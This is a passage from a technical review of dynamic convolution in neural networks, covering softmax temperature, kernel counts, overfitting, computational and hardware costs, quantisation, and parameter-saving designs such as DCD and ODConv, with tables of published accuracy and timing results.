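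Kernel mixing also overlaps with squeeze-and-excitation, which generates channel scales. Chen and colleagues trained MobileNetV3-Small with and without each. The network scored 65.4% with neither, 67.4% with squeeze-and-excitation, 69.6% with kernel mixing and 70.3% with both. Together they added 4.9 points, less than the 6.2-point sum of their separate gains.

In *KernelWarehouse*, Li and Yao (2024) retrained both designs under the same settings. On ResNet-18, the static network scored 70.3%, CondConv with eight kernels 72.0%, and the design by Chen and colleagues 72.8%. They then used a newer training recipe with three times as many passes through the data and stronger image distortions. The gain from Chen and colleagues' layer rose to 3.4 points on ResNet-18, but on ResNet-50 it was only 0.6 points (78.4% to 79.0%), although the number of parameters went from 26 million to 101 million.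 When Li and Yao used these ResNet-50 networks for object detection, the static and dynamic versions both scored 39.6.

These results are well behind those of later static networks. In the same experiments, a static ConvNeXt-Tiny, from 2022, reached 82.1% with 29 million parameters. Mixing a few whole kernels is worthwhile mostly in small networks, where the gain is large and computation has to stay low.

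### Why a plain softmax starves most kernels

When Chen and colleagues first converted a half-width MobileNetV2 to dynamic convolution, its accuracy fell from 65.4% to 64.8%, even though it had about twice as many parameters. They used four kernels in every layer except the first, weighted by an ordinary softmax.

The cause lies in how the training signal reaches each kernel. Let $L$ be the error on one image and $W = \sum_k \pi_k W_k$ the blended kernel. By the chain rule,

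$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_k} = \pi_k\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial W}$$

A candidate with a mixing weight of 0.02 therefore gets a fiftieth of the signal that the blended kernel gets. Early in training, the softmax tends to give nearly all the weight to one candidate, so the others hardly change. The small mixing weight also makes it hard for a neglected kernel to recover. With $g_k = \partial L/\partial \pi_k$, the signal to its score is

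$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = \pi_k\Big(g_k - \sum_j \pi_j g_j\Big)$$

which also shrinks with $\pi_k$. Even if using the kernel more would reduce the error, its score rises only slowly.

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to divide the scores by a number $\tau$, called the temperature, before the softmax:

$$\pi_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

If four kernels have scores of 4, 1, 0 and 0, their mixing weights at $\tau = 1$ are 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02, and the top kernel's training signal is 55 times as strong as that of either kernel with a score of 0. At $\tau = 30$, the weights are 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24, and all four kernels learn at similar rates.

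| Half-width MobileNetV2 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Static | 65.4 |
| $\tau = 1$ | 64.8 |
| $\tau = 5$ | 65.7 |
| $\tau = 10$ | 67.5 |
| $\tau = 20$ | 69.4 |
| $\tau = 30$ | 69.4 |
| $\tau = 40$ | 69.2 |
| $\tau$ lowered from 30 to 1 over the first 10 epochs | 69.9 |

These networks trained for 300 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training images. The network in the last row, called temperature annealing, trains for 290 epochs at $\tau = 1$ and gets the best result, even though $\tau = 1$ does worst when training starts with it. Sharp mixing weights are evidently harmless once all the kernels have had some training. They may even help, since a high temperature makes it harder for the generator to give one kernel a much larger weight than the others.

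The harm also grows with the number of layers that mix kernels. When Chen and colleagues converted only the last convolution in each block, about a third of the layers, the network reached 65.9% at $\tau = 1$, slightly above the static version, and 68.2% at $\tau = 30$.

Later studies disagree about how much the temperature matters. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *FMDConv*, lowered it by 3 per epoch from various starting values and tested on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Accuracy was 72.0% with a constant temperature of 1 and 75.0% with a starting temperature of 40, but only 73.6% with a starting temperature of 43, which adds one epoch to the schedule. A drop of 1.4 points from such a small change suggests that much of the variation is noise. Zhang and colleagues also had no separate validation set for choosing the temperature, so the best value probably looks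 better than it is.

Wang and colleagues found that annealing didn't help their speech networks. They suggest that different kernels dominate at different moments of a recording, so every kernel gets trained anyway. *Seeing Through WiFi* (Gian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that estimates body poses from radio signals. Raising the temperature from 1 to 30 improved its main score by less than one point at each of four generator sizes. The network mixes kernels in only three layers, compared with about 50 in the converted MobileNetV2, so the small gain is consistent with Chen and colleagues' observation that starvation gets worse as more layers mix kernels.

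### What the sum-to-one constraint does

Chen and colleagues give a geometric reason for making the mixing weights sum to 1. Each candidate kernel can be seen as a point in a space with one dimension per kernel weight. If the mixing weights are positive and sum to 1, a blend of three candidates lies in the triangle with those candidates at its corners. With more candidates, the blend lies in their convex hull, the smallest region without dents that contains them all.

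If each mixing weight can instead take any value between 0 and 1, as in CondConv, the blended kernels fill a slanted box. One corner is the origin, where all the mixing weights are 0, and the opposite corner is $W_1 + W_2 + W_3$. Chen and colleagues describe this region as two pyramids. The triangle is a slice through the box.

Many points in the box produce kernels that differ only in strength. The mixing weights (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) produce the same pattern of kernel weights, with the second four times as strong. Dividing each set by its sum gives (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) in both cases. The sum-to-one constraint reduces each line of such kernels to a single point, so the generator only has to learn the proportions. However, the layer can no longer make all its filters stronger or weaker for a particular image without changing their patterns.

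Chen and colleagues say that keeping the blended kernel inside the convex hull of the layer's kernels makes the generator much easier to train, but none of their ablations changes this constraint alone. Li and Yao's results suggest that the exact shape of the allowed region matters little with four kernels. They replaced the softmax in Chen and colleagues' layer with a function that allows negative mixing weights and makes their absolute values sum to 1, so the blended kernel can fall outside the hull. ResNet-18 scored 73.7% with this function and 73.8% with the softmax. Negative weights helped considerably in Li and Yao's own design, which mixes many more kernel pieces, each of them small.

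### Sigmoid against softmax

Yang and colleagues seem to contradict Chen and colleagues. On a quarter-width MobileNetV1 with 32 kernels per layer, CondConv scored 62.0% with its usual sigmoid and 60.5% with a softmax. Yang and colleagues concluded that a single image often benefits from several kernels at once.

Temperature explains most of the conflict. Yang and colleagues mention no temperature for their softmax, so they presumably used the ordinary version, which left kernels undertrained in Chen and colleagues' experiments. A sigmoid avoids this problem because the scores start near 0, so every mixing weight starts near 0.5, and raising one doesn't lower the others. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the sigmoid spreads the weights evenly in early training. Both results therefore suggest that every kernel needs a substantial mixing weight at first.

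The ordinary softmax was also less harmful in CondConv. It scored 1.5 points lower than the sigmoid but still well above the static network, which scored about 50%. Yang and colleagues had converted only the later layers, which would limit the starvation.

Their own explanation may also be partly right. In the last layer of a trained half-width network, most mixing weights were close to 0 or 1. A sigmoid can set several weights near 1 for the same image, which a softmax can't do.

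The evidence is less clear on whether a softmax with a well-chosen temperature beats a sigmoid. Chen and colleagues report 75.2% accuracy for their MobileNetV2, which uses softmax, and 74.6% for CondConv's, which uses sigmoid. Li and Yao's ResNet-18 results also favour the softmax design, but the two designs also differ in the number of kernels and in the generator. The closest to a controlled comparison is in KernelWarehouse, Li and Yao's own design, where changing only this function gave 72.7% with softmax and 72.1% with sigmoid. For a layer with four kernels, a softmax with temperature annealing is a sensible default.

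### How many kernels to store

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, two kernels gave higher accuracy than one at every network size they tried, and accuracy stopped rising after four. They attribute this leveling off to the difficulty of training more kernels together with the generator and to the larger network being more likely to overfit, meaning that it fits peculiarities of the training images that don't carry over to new ones.

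A layer can benefit from more than four kernels. Yang and colleagues trained MobileNetV1 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 kernels per layer, and accuracy rose with each increase as long as they used enough regularisation. A half-width network with 32 kernels per layer reached 71.6% accuracy, about the same as a full-width static network, and needed only a third of the arithmetic.

Newer studies also give mixed results. The table compares Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 network, Gian and colleagues' pose network and Wang and colleagues' speech network. The pose score is the percentage of body joints that the network places within a fifth of the torso's length of the correct position. PESQ is an automatic estimate of how listeners would rate the speech, and higher scores are better.

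| Kernels | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) | Joints placed correctly (%) | Speech quality (PESQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.1 | 53.5 | 2.31 |
| 2 | 73.8 | 54.9 | |
| 3 | | 55.0 | |
| 4 | 75.0 | 54.9 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 74.7 | | 2.43 |
| 16 | 73.1 | | 2.44 |
| 32 | | | 2.45 |
| 64 | | | 2.47 |

In the speech network, going from one kernel to four improved PESQ by 0.09, and going from four to 64 added only 0.07 more. Unlike the speech network, the CIFAR-100 and pose estimation networks also generate scales for channels or frequencies, so they adapt to the input even in the single-kernel row. Mixing adds at most 0.9 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 in pose estimation. On CIFAR-100, two kernels did worse than one and 16 did worst of all, so it isn't certain that four kernels are better than one there.

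Extra kernels can also end up nearly identical. According to *Frequency Dynamic Convolution for Dense Image Prediction* (2025), the kernels in conventional dynamic convolutions learn very similar frequency responses, so they pass and suppress much the same coarse and fine patterns. Mixing two similar kernels gives another similar kernel, whatever the mixing weights.

A layer can also generate every kernel weight directly instead of blending stored kernels. Wang and colleagues tried this and got a PESQ of 2.45, the same as with 32 stored kernels and a similar number of parameters. Direct generation needed about 40% more arithmetic because the generator had to output so many numbers.

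### Overfitting

Both groups reduced overfitting with two standard methods: dropout, which sets a random share of a layer's inputs to zero during training, and mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Chen and colleagues also used label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Among their MobileNetV2 networks, they applied dropout and label smoothing only to the wider versions, and mixup only to the full-width one. Yang and colleagues added AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen image distortions. For large ResNets, they also switched off randomly chosen candidate kernels during training so the network couldn't rely too heavily on any one of them.

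The generator can overfit as well, even with the number of kernels unchanged. Yang and colleagues tried several generators in their quarter-width network with 32 kernels, without dropout or extra image distortions:

| Generator | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One fully connected layer (the usual design) | 62.0 |
| Hidden layer, an eighth of the input size | 57.7 |
| Hidden layer, same size as the input | 62.2 |
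| Hidden layer, eight times the input size | 54.1 |
| Also reads the previous layer's mixing weights | 60.3 |
| Every second layer reuses the previous mixing weights | 62.5 |
| One set of mixing weights for the whole network | 56.5 |

The largest generator lost almost 8 points, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The smallest hidden layer also did badly, perhaps because it had too few units to carry the information for 32 mixing weights. Chen and colleagues' hidden layer is a quarter of the input size, but it has to produce only four mixing weights. Sharing mixing weights between neighbouring layers did not lower the score here and may have raised it slightly, but sharing them across the whole network lowered it by 5.5 points.

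### Which layers to convert

Converting the later layers brings most of the benefit. Yang and colleagues varied where their quarter-width MobileNetV1 switched from static to mixed kernels. Their implementation treats the final classification layer as a convolution, so that layer can mix kernels too.

| Layers with mixed kernels | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 50.0 |
| Final classification layer only | 54.2 |
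| Block 13 onwards | 59.5 |
| Block 7 onwards, except the classification layer | 60.2 |
| Block 7 onwards | 62.0 |
| Block 5 onwards | 62.0 |
| Block 1 onwards | 62.5 |

Converting the first six blocks as well added only half a point. In early layers, the mixing weights were nearly the same for pictures of cliffs, pugs, goldfish and planes. This suggests that early layers benefit less from kernels that depend on the image, because they mostly detect edges and textures, which all kinds of images contain. The weights differed more between classes in later layers. In the last layer, one kernel was most active for wheeled vehicles and another for brown and black dog breeds. Ma and colleagues also found that WeightNet's generated kernels helped far more in the last stage than in the first.

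Chen and colleagues tested kernel mixing in the three convolutions of each MobileNetV2 block. The first expands the number of channels, the second filters each channel separately with a 3 × 3 kernel, and the third reduces the number of channels. In the half-width network, accuracy was 67.4% with mixing only in the expanding or only in the filtering convolution, 68.2% with mixing only in the reducing convolution, and 69.4% with mixing in all three. If storage is limited, the reducing convolutions in the later blocks are therefore a good place to start.

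### Speech and radio signals

For speech enhancement, which removes background noise from recordings, Wang and colleagues had to change the generator's input. A recording first becomes a spectrogram, an array of the energy at each frequency and moment. Pooling over the whole spectrogram would mean waiting until the speaker had finished, which is useless in a phone call or a hearing aid. It would also produce a single kernel for the whole recording, even when speech and noise alternate.

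The layer blends a new kernel for every frame, a slice of sound that starts 16 milliseconds after the previous one. The generator measures the energy in each channel by squaring the features and averaging them over frequency. A small recurrent network then combines these energies with information it has kept from earlier frames.

With eight kernels, this raised PESQ from 2.31 to 2.43. Pooling over the whole recording gave 2.41, and using only the current frame gave 2.39. On this measure, adapting to each frame beat pooling over the whole recording only when the generator could also use earlier frames. As with images, smaller networks gained more. The smallest improved from 2.13 to 2.29, and a much larger one from 2.61 to 2.62.

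In one recording with two speakers, a single kernel dominated while the higher-pitched speaker talked, four others handled the lower-pitched voice, and the remaining three were active mainly during noise.

Wang and colleagues also used the algebra of mixing to save arithmetic. Two static linear layers in a row are equivalent to one static layer, but two mixing layers are equivalent to a single layer with $K^2$ candidates:

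$$\Big(\sum_j a_j A_j\Big)\Big(\sum_i b_i B_i\Big) = \sum_{j,i} a_j b_i\,(A_j B_i)$$

With eight kernels in each layer, the pair acts like one layer with 64 kernels. It is less flexible than a layer with 64 independent kernels because it generates only 16 mixing weights, and every combined weight is a product of two of them. In tests, one layer with eight kernels reached a PESQ of 2.34, the pair reached 2.36, and one layer with 64 independent kernels reached 2.39. The 64-kernel layer also matched the full design, which has an activation function between the two layers, while using about a sixth less arithmetic but nearly twice as many parameters.

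Gian and colleagues apply kernel mixing to WiFi signals, which change when a body moves between the transmitter and the receiver. Their network estimates the positions of 17 body joints from the strength of the signal at many frequencies. It learns from poses that a separate vision network extracted from camera images, and after training it works without the camera. The generator computes a mean for each channel and a mean for each frequency, because the channel means alone would hide differences between frequencies.

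On people not in the training data, static convolutions placed 23.2% of joints correctly. Chen and colleagues' layer raised this to 31.2%, and the version with frequency information reached 43.9%. The average error fell from 247 to 215 and then to 179 millimetres. Since the number of kernels made little difference in this network, most of the second improvement probably comes from letting the generator read and weight individual frequencies.

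## Counting the cost in parameters, arithmetic and time

A layer with four candidate kernels stores about four times as many weights as a static layer, but usually does only slightly more arithmetic per image. How much longer it takes to run depends on the hardware, the software and the number of images it processes at once.

### Deriving the multiply-adds

Take a convolution with $D \times D$ kernels, $C_{in}$ input channels and $C_{out}$ output channels, whose input and output both have $H \times W$ positions. Each output number is a weighted sum of $C_{in}D^2$ inputs, and there are $HW\,C_{out}$ output numbers. Chen and colleagues add the cost of blending the kernels, which they call aggregation, and of computing the mixing weights, which they call attention:

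$$\text{convolution} = HW\,C_{in}C_{out}D^2$$

$$\text{aggregation} = K\,C_{in}C_{out}D^2 + K\,C_{out}$$

$$\text{attention} = HW\,C_{in} + \frac{C_{in}^2}{4} + \frac{C_{in}K}{4}$$

The first term of the aggregation cost is for the weights of the blended kernel, each of which is a sum of $K$ products, and the second is for the biases. The three attention terms are the costs of the pooling, the fully connected layer that maps the channel means to a quarter as many values, and the layer that outputs $K$ scores.

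Without the biases, aggregation takes $K/(HW)$ times as many multiply-adds as convolution. The channels and the kernel size cancel, so the ratio depends only on the number of candidates and the size of the feature map. The table lists the multiply-adds, in millions, for a layer with 3 × 3 kernels, 256 input and output channels and $K = 4$.

| Feature map | Convolution | Aggregation | Attention | Aggregation / convolution |
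|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 × 56 | 1,849.7 | 2.36 | 0.82 | 0.1% |
| 14 × 14 | 115.6 | 2.36 | 0.07 | 2.0% |
| 7 × 7 | 28.9 | 2.36 | 0.03 | 8.2% |

Yang and colleagues point out that increasing capacity by adding a weight to a candidate kernel takes one extra multiply-add per image, whereas adding it to a static convolution takes one at every position.

A fully connected layer uses each weight only once, so it has no such advantage. With $HW = 1$, blending four candidates takes four times as much arithmetic as the layer itself. Running the four layers separately and blending their outputs is hardly better, because that also takes four times the arithmetic. The quarter-width MobileNetV1 that Yang and colleagues tested has a classifier with 256 inputs and 1,000 outputs, or 256,000 weights. Mixing 32 candidates there should take about 8.2 million multiply-adds, and their measured total rose from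 41.2 to 49.3 million when they converted only this layer. In their usual version, which also mixes kernels in the later convolutions, the classifier accounts for more than half of the added arithmetic.

Attention adds proportionally more arithmetic to depthwise convolutions, which do little of their own. With 256 channels on a 14 × 14 map, a 3 × 3 depthwise convolution takes 0.45 million multiply-adds, and the weight generator adds 15% to that. Chen and colleagues' totals for full-width MobileNetV2, which has many such layers, reflect this overhead. The static network takes 300.0 million multiply-adds, and the dynamic one takes 309.5 million with two kernels, 312.9 million with four and 319.8 million with eight. Each extra kernel adds about 1.7 million. Four kernels account for roughly 7 of the 12.9 million added, and the other 6 million must come mostly from the parts of the generator whose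 arithmetic does not depend on $K$.

Storage grows much faster. The example layer goes from 0.59 to 2.36 million weights, plus about 17,000 for the generator. MobileNetV2 grows from 3.5 to 11.1 million parameters and ResNet-18 from 11.1 to 42.7 million. The 0.35-width MobileNetV2 grows only from 1.7 to 2.8 million, because most of its weights are in the classifier, which stays static. Later designs store smaller kernels or share them between layers.

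### Why time rises more than arithmetic

Chen and colleagues timed MobileNetV2 on one core of a server processor, with one image at a time and four kernels per layer.

| Width | Static (ms) | Dynamic (ms) | Increase in time | Increase in multiply-adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 127.9 | 141.2 | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 110.5 | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.6 | 77.4 | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| 0.35 | 61.1 | 67.4 | 10.3% | 4.7% |

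They believe the time rises more because software libraries have optimised convolution more thoroughly than global average pooling and small matrix products. Multiply-adds predict time poorly even for the static networks here. The narrowest does a fifth as much arithmetic as the widest but takes almost half as long.

A count of multiply-adds leaves out the time spent moving data. On a 14 × 14 map, a convolution uses each weight 196 times after loading it, while blending uses each stored weight once. For *Apple Neural Engine*, Bryngelson (2026) reverse-engineered the accelerator in Apple's phones and computers and measured its performance. The version in the M1 family of chips performs about 12 trillion operations per second and reads about 85 gigabytes per second from main memory. At that peak arithmetic rate, the example convolution would take 19 microseconds, counting each multiply-add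 as two operations. Reading its four candidate kernels as 16-bit numbers (4.7 MB) would take about 55 microseconds. On such a chip, blending could therefore take almost three times as long as the convolution, even though it needs only 2% of the arithmetic. Real times are longer for both, since every call to the engine takes at least 230 microseconds.

### Processing many images at once

Large batches make static layers efficient because the hardware loads a kernel once and applies it to every image. A dynamic layer loses this advantage because it blends a separate kernel for each image. For a batch of 64, the example layer's blended kernels take 75.5 MB in 16-bit numbers, compared with 1.2 MB for a single static kernel. The feature maps they filter take only 6.4 MB.

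Blending the candidates' outputs instead of their weights avoids this. The table compares the two methods for the example layer on a 14 × 14 map, leaving out the generator.

| | Blend the kernels first | Blend the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply-adds per image, $K = 4$ | 118.0 million | 462.6 million |
| Multiply-adds per image, $K = 8$ | 120.3 million | 925.2 million |
| Kernels to convolve with, 64 images, $K = 4$ | 75.5 MB | 4.7 MB |
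| Images that share a kernel | 1 | 64 |

Blending the outputs takes almost $K$ times the arithmetic but keeps the large batches that accelerators are built for. The extra arithmetic explains why Yang and colleagues found that this method trained faster only with four kernels or fewer. That limit presumably depends on the hardware, so it is worth measuring again on a newer accelerator.

*Omni-Dimensional Dynamic Convolution* (2022) introduced ODConv, which needs even more memory. It generates separate weights for a kernel's positions, its input channels, its output channels and the candidates. According to *KernelDNA* (2025), ODConv's weight array holds every rescaled candidate for every image. In the example layer, with 64 images and four candidates, the array would take up 302 MB. Li and Yao also found that ODConv needs much more memory than Chen and colleagues' layer, in both training and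 inference. In Zhang and colleagues' FMDConv experiments, a ResNet-18 with ODConv took 1,236 seconds per epoch to train on ImageNet, about twice the 626 seconds with CondConv.

KernelDNA avoids the problem by using a fixed-size kernel array for the whole batch, so it can run an ordinary convolution. A ResNet-18 with KernelDNA processed 7,683 images per second, 9% fewer than the static network's 8,463.

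### Shrinking the network to save time

Chen and colleagues keep the network's width and use the extra kernels to raise accuracy. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DyNet*, instead remove channels and use dynamic kernels to recover the lost accuracy. Each output filter blends six stored filters using its own mixing weights. They timed the networks on a desktop processor, one image at a time.

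| Network | Error, static → DyNet (%) | Reduction in arithmetic | Time, static → DyNet (ms) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 28.00 → 28.27 | 54.7% | 109.1 → 58.3 | 1.87× |
| ResNet-18 | 30.41 → 31.01 | 67.2% | 90.7 → 68.7 | 1.32× |
| ResNet-50 | 23.67 → 23.75 | 71.3% | 199.6 → 135.1 | 1.48× |

If running time fell in proportion to arithmetic, the speedups would be about 2.2, 3.1 and 3.5. The networks with the largest reductions in arithmetic gained the least speed.

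The saving comes from the narrower layers, since dynamic kernels only add operations. An equally narrow MobileNetV2 with static kernels takes 129 million operations and has 2.16 million parameters, compared with 135 million and 7.36 million for DyNet, but its error is 33.57%. DyNet with one stored filter per output, which amounts to generating channel scales, has an error of 30.85%, so about half of the accuracy that DyNet regains doesn't depend on mixing filters.

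DyNet blends outputs during training, and each training step on 32 GPUs took 45% longer for MobileNetV2, 25% longer for ResNet-18 and 66% longer for ResNet-50. The speedup at inference grew with image size, as the formulas predict, because blending kernels takes the same amount of computation at any image size, while the convolutions take more on larger images.

### Quantising a kernel that doesn't exist yet

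Quantisation stores weights as small integers, usually with 8 bits. Each weight $w$ becomes an integer $q$ such that $w \approx s\,(q - z)$, where many weights share the scale $s$ and the offset $z$. Software can choose the scale for static weights once, before the network is used, but a blended kernel does not exist until the image arrives. Even if all the candidate kernels are in 8-bit form, a weighted sum of integers is usually not an integer, so the layer has to round the blended kernel again for every image.

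A softmax makes it easier to choose a fixed quantisation scale. It keeps each blended weight between the smallest and largest corresponding candidate weights, so a scale that covers all the candidates also covers every blend. With CondConv's sigmoid, a blended weight can be up to $K$ times as large as the largest candidate weight, and a fixed scale that allows for this leaves fewer integer levels for ordinary blends. Chen and colleagues describe quantisation as complementary to their method but report no results for a quantised network.

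The difficulty is greatest in binary networks, where every weight is +1 or −1. Bulat, Martinez and Tzimiropoulos (2020), in *High-Capacity Expert Binary Networks*, point out that a blend of binary kernels is no longer binary, and that converting it back makes training unstable and takes more memory. Binary convolutions also need so little computation that the extra work of blending becomes noticeable. Their layer therefore selects one stored kernel per image. The network uses only that kernel to compute its output, but during training the gradient to the generator passes through a softmax, so the scores of unselected kernels can still change. They first train a single kernel, copy it to all the candidates and then continue training. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 60.9% with one kernel to 63.8% with four and 64.0% with eight, for the same number of binary operations. Selection would also suit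 8-bit networks, since each stored kernel can have its own scale set in advance.

### Phone chips expect constant weights

Phones run neural networks on special processors called neural processing units (NPUs). According to *Accelerating Mobile Language Model via Speculative Decoding and NPU-Coordinated Execution* (2025), an NPU's arithmetic units typically load a block of weights and keep it in place while the data streams through. Most NPU software tools also require a fixed graph of operations with fixed array sizes. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (2026) adds that these chips favour quantisation scales that the developer calibrates in advance. A dynamic convolution can keep its array sizes fixed, because only the kernel's values change, but the requirement for constant weights is harder to meet.

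Coral's *TensorFlow models on the Edge TPU* lists 8-bit quantisation and parameters that are constant at compile time among the conditions for full acceleration on Google's Edge TPU, an accelerator for small devices. The first unsupported operation and everything after it run on the CPU, and running even a small part there can make the whole network ten times slower. Generating a kernel in an early layer would therefore remove nearly all the acceleration. Channel scales avoid this problem because the layer can multiply the feature map by them and keep the kernel constant.

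Kernel mixing could also meet the condition by running each candidate kernel as a static convolution and blending the outputs, but this gives up the low multiply-add count that made mixing attractive. The half-width MobileNetV2 with four kernels would then need more than 350 million multiply-adds to reach 69.9% accuracy, while the full-width static network reaches 72.0% with 300 million.

Apple's engine is more flexible, at least through private interfaces that Apple doesn't support. Its compiler normally builds the weights into the program. In *Orion*, Kumaresan (2026) trained a small language model on the engine. Recompiling the program after each weight update took 4.2 seconds, while replacing the weight files and reloading them took 0.49 seconds. Both methods would be far too slow to repeat for every image. A program can also receive weights as ordinary inputs. Kumaresan did this with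 small correction matrices, and Bryngelson did it with a complete convolution kernel. Bryngelson's program gave correct results for one image, but compiling it for two or more crashed the compiler service.

Generated kernels may also be unable to use Apple's weight compression, because the compiler accepts compressed weights only as constants. A kernel computed at run time would have to use 16-bit weights. On the M1, a group of convolutions limited by memory speed ran 2.37 times as fast with 4-bit weights as with 16-bit weights.

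Generated kernels can run on ordinary phone processors, but they lose some optimisations there too. XNNPACK, a library that runs networks on phone processors, rearranges static weights before the first image so that the processor can read them in order (Ng and Dukhan, 2022, *Memory efficient inference with XNNPack*). A generated kernel changes with each image, so software would have to rearrange it every time or skip the step.

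### What a fair cost report contains

An efficiency report should give the number of stored parameters and multiply-adds, including those for the generator and the blending. It should also state the image size, because blending that adds 8% to the multiply-adds on one feature map adds 2% on a map with four times as many positions. Fewer parameters do not guarantee a faster network. In the first version of their KernelWarehouse paper, Li and Yao acknowledged that their design usually ran slower than other dynamic convolutions of similar size because it computes so many mixtures.

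Reports of running time need to state the device, software, numerical precision and batch size. The time to process a single image matters on a phone, and on a server so do throughput and peak memory at the batch size it will use. Reports should also include training time, since a network like DyNet can run faster but take longer to train.

The report should also list the layers that generate their kernels. In the speed tests in *Omni-Dimensional Dynamic Convolution*, CondConv was the fastest dynamic method on CPUs and GPUs, but it was used only in the last few blocks and the classifier. Networks with ODConv in the same places were more accurate and more efficient than those with CondConv.

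Finally, the comparison should include a static network of similar accuracy, trained with the same recipe. Yang and colleagues' dynamic MobileNetV2 reached 74.6% accuracy with 329 million multiply-adds, while a wider static version needed 585 million to reach 74.5%. A deeper version of their dynamic EfficientNet-B0 used only 12% less arithmetic than EfficientNet-B1, a stronger static network, and reached 79.5% accuracy against 79.2%. The saving in time can be smaller than the saving in arithmetic. Chen and colleagues' half-width dynamic MobileNetV2 uses 51% less arithmetic than the three-quarter-width static one but takes only 22% less time, at about the same accuracy (69.9% and 69.8%).

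## Cutting the number of stored parameters

A layer with $K$ candidate kernels stores $K$ times as many kernel weights as a static layer. *Omni-Dimensional Dynamic Convolution* reports that converting only some of ResNet-50's layers to CondConv, with eight kernels each, increased the network from 25.6 million parameters to 129.9 million.

One remedy is pruning, which sets the least useful weights to zero so that they need not be stored. According to Li and Yao, a 2023 design called SD-Conv prunes Chen and colleagues' candidates in several rounds and retrains the network after each. *KernelDNA* describes the result as less accurate, with an unpredictable running time. Blending also fills in many of the zeros, because a blended weight is zero only where all the candidates have a zero. If each of four candidates keeps a random 30% of its weights, about 76% of the blended kernel's weights are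 nonzero.

### A static kernel with a small correction

Take a 1 × 1 convolution with $C$ input and $C$ output channels, whose kernel is a $C \times C$ matrix. Let $W_0$ be the average of the candidate kernels and $\Delta W_k$ the difference between candidate $k$ and that average. Because the mixing weights sum to 1,

$$W(x) = \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,(W_0 + \Delta W_k) = W_0 + \sum_k \pi_k(x)\,\Delta W_k$$

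A dynamic convolution layer can be written as a static kernel plus an input-dependent correction. In *Revisiting Dynamic Convolution via Matrix Decomposition*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue that the usual mixture of $K$ candidate kernels stores this correction wastefully. Any $C \times C$ matrix is a sum of at most $C$ matrices that are each the product of a column and a row. The $K$ candidates store up to $KC$ such products, but the generator can only scale all of a candidate's products by the same factor.

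Their replacement, dynamic convolution decomposition (DCD), is

$$W(x) = \Lambda(x)\,W_0 + P\,\Phi(x)\,Q^\top$$

The static matrix $Q^\top$ compresses the $C$ input channels into $L$ channels, the generated $L \times L$ matrix $\Phi(x)$ recombines them, and the static matrix $P$ expands the result to $C$ channels. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda(x)$ contains a generated scale for each filter of the static kernel. If the generator's hidden layer has $C/r$ units, the number of stored weights is

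$$C^2 + 2CL + (2C + L^2)\,\frac{C}{r}$$

Li and colleagues choose $L$ by halving $C$ until it is below $\sqrt C$. With $C = 256$, $L = 8$ and $r = 16$, the layer stores 65,536 + 4,096 + 9,216 = 78,848 weights, 1.2 times as many as a static kernel. Four candidate kernels would take 262,144 weights.

This structure also makes parts of the layer less likely to go untrained. Each column of $P$ is multiplied by $L$ different generated numbers, so a few small ones can't cut off its training signal. In Li and colleagues' experiments, DCD's error fell faster during training than the error of Chen and colleagues' layer, even when that layer used a high softmax temperature.

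On a half-width MobileNetV2, the static network scored 65.4% on ImageNet. Generating only the filter scales raised this to 68.2%, generating only the correction gave 69.2%, and generating both gave 69.8%. The correction can be very small, since the network still scored 68.7% with a quarter of the usual $L$.

For 3 × 3 kernels, Li and colleagues first let the correction change all nine positions, which raised ResNet-18's accuracy from 70.4% to 71.3%. When they restricted it to the centre position, which amounts to adding a dynamic 1 × 1 convolution to a static 3 × 3 one, accuracy reached 73.1%. Recombining channels evidently mattered more in this design than changing a filter's spatial pattern. The centre-only network has 14.0 million parameters, while Chen and colleagues' version has 42.7 million and reached 72.7%.

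On full-width MobileNetV2, DCD used half the parameters of Chen and colleagues' layer and matched its published accuracy of 75.2%. "Omni-Dimensional Dynamic Convolution" (ODConv) reports results for both designs retrained for 150 epochs with the same settings. DCD scored 74.2% to the other layer's 74.9% at full width, and 69.3% to 69.1% at half width. DCD is a good way to save storage, but it is not clearly more accurate.

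### Scaling one kernel in three directions

ODConv, the design in *Omni-Dimensional Dynamic Convolution*, starts from the observation that a mixing weight multiplies every number in a candidate kernel alike. It generates further scales for the output channels, the input channels and the positions within the kernel. The weight for output channel $o$, input channel $c$ and position $\delta$ becomes

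$$W(x)_{o,c,\delta} = f_o(x)\;g_c(x)\;s_\delta(x)\sum_k \pi_k(x)\,W_{k,o,c,\delta}$$

In this form, all candidates share the same $f$, $g$ and $s$, as they do in the paper's main experiments. A layer with 3 × 3 kernels and 256 input and output channels needs 256 + 256 + 9 = 521 scales. The generator, whose hidden layer is a sixteenth of the input size, stores 12,432 weights to produce them, about 2% of the number in one static kernel. Scaling therefore adds very little storage as long as the layer has only one kernel.

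The next table shows what each set of scales contributes on ResNet-18 with a larger generator, whose hidden layer is a quarter the size of the input.

| Generated scales | Candidate kernels | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (static network) | 1 | 11.69 | 70.25 |
| Output channels | 1 | 12.28 | 71.46 |
| Input channels | 1 | 12.26 | 72.07 |
| Positions in the kernel | 1 | 11.98 | 72.42 |
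| All three | 1 | 12.58 | 73.41 |
| All three, with mixing weights | 4 | 45.54 | 74.33 |

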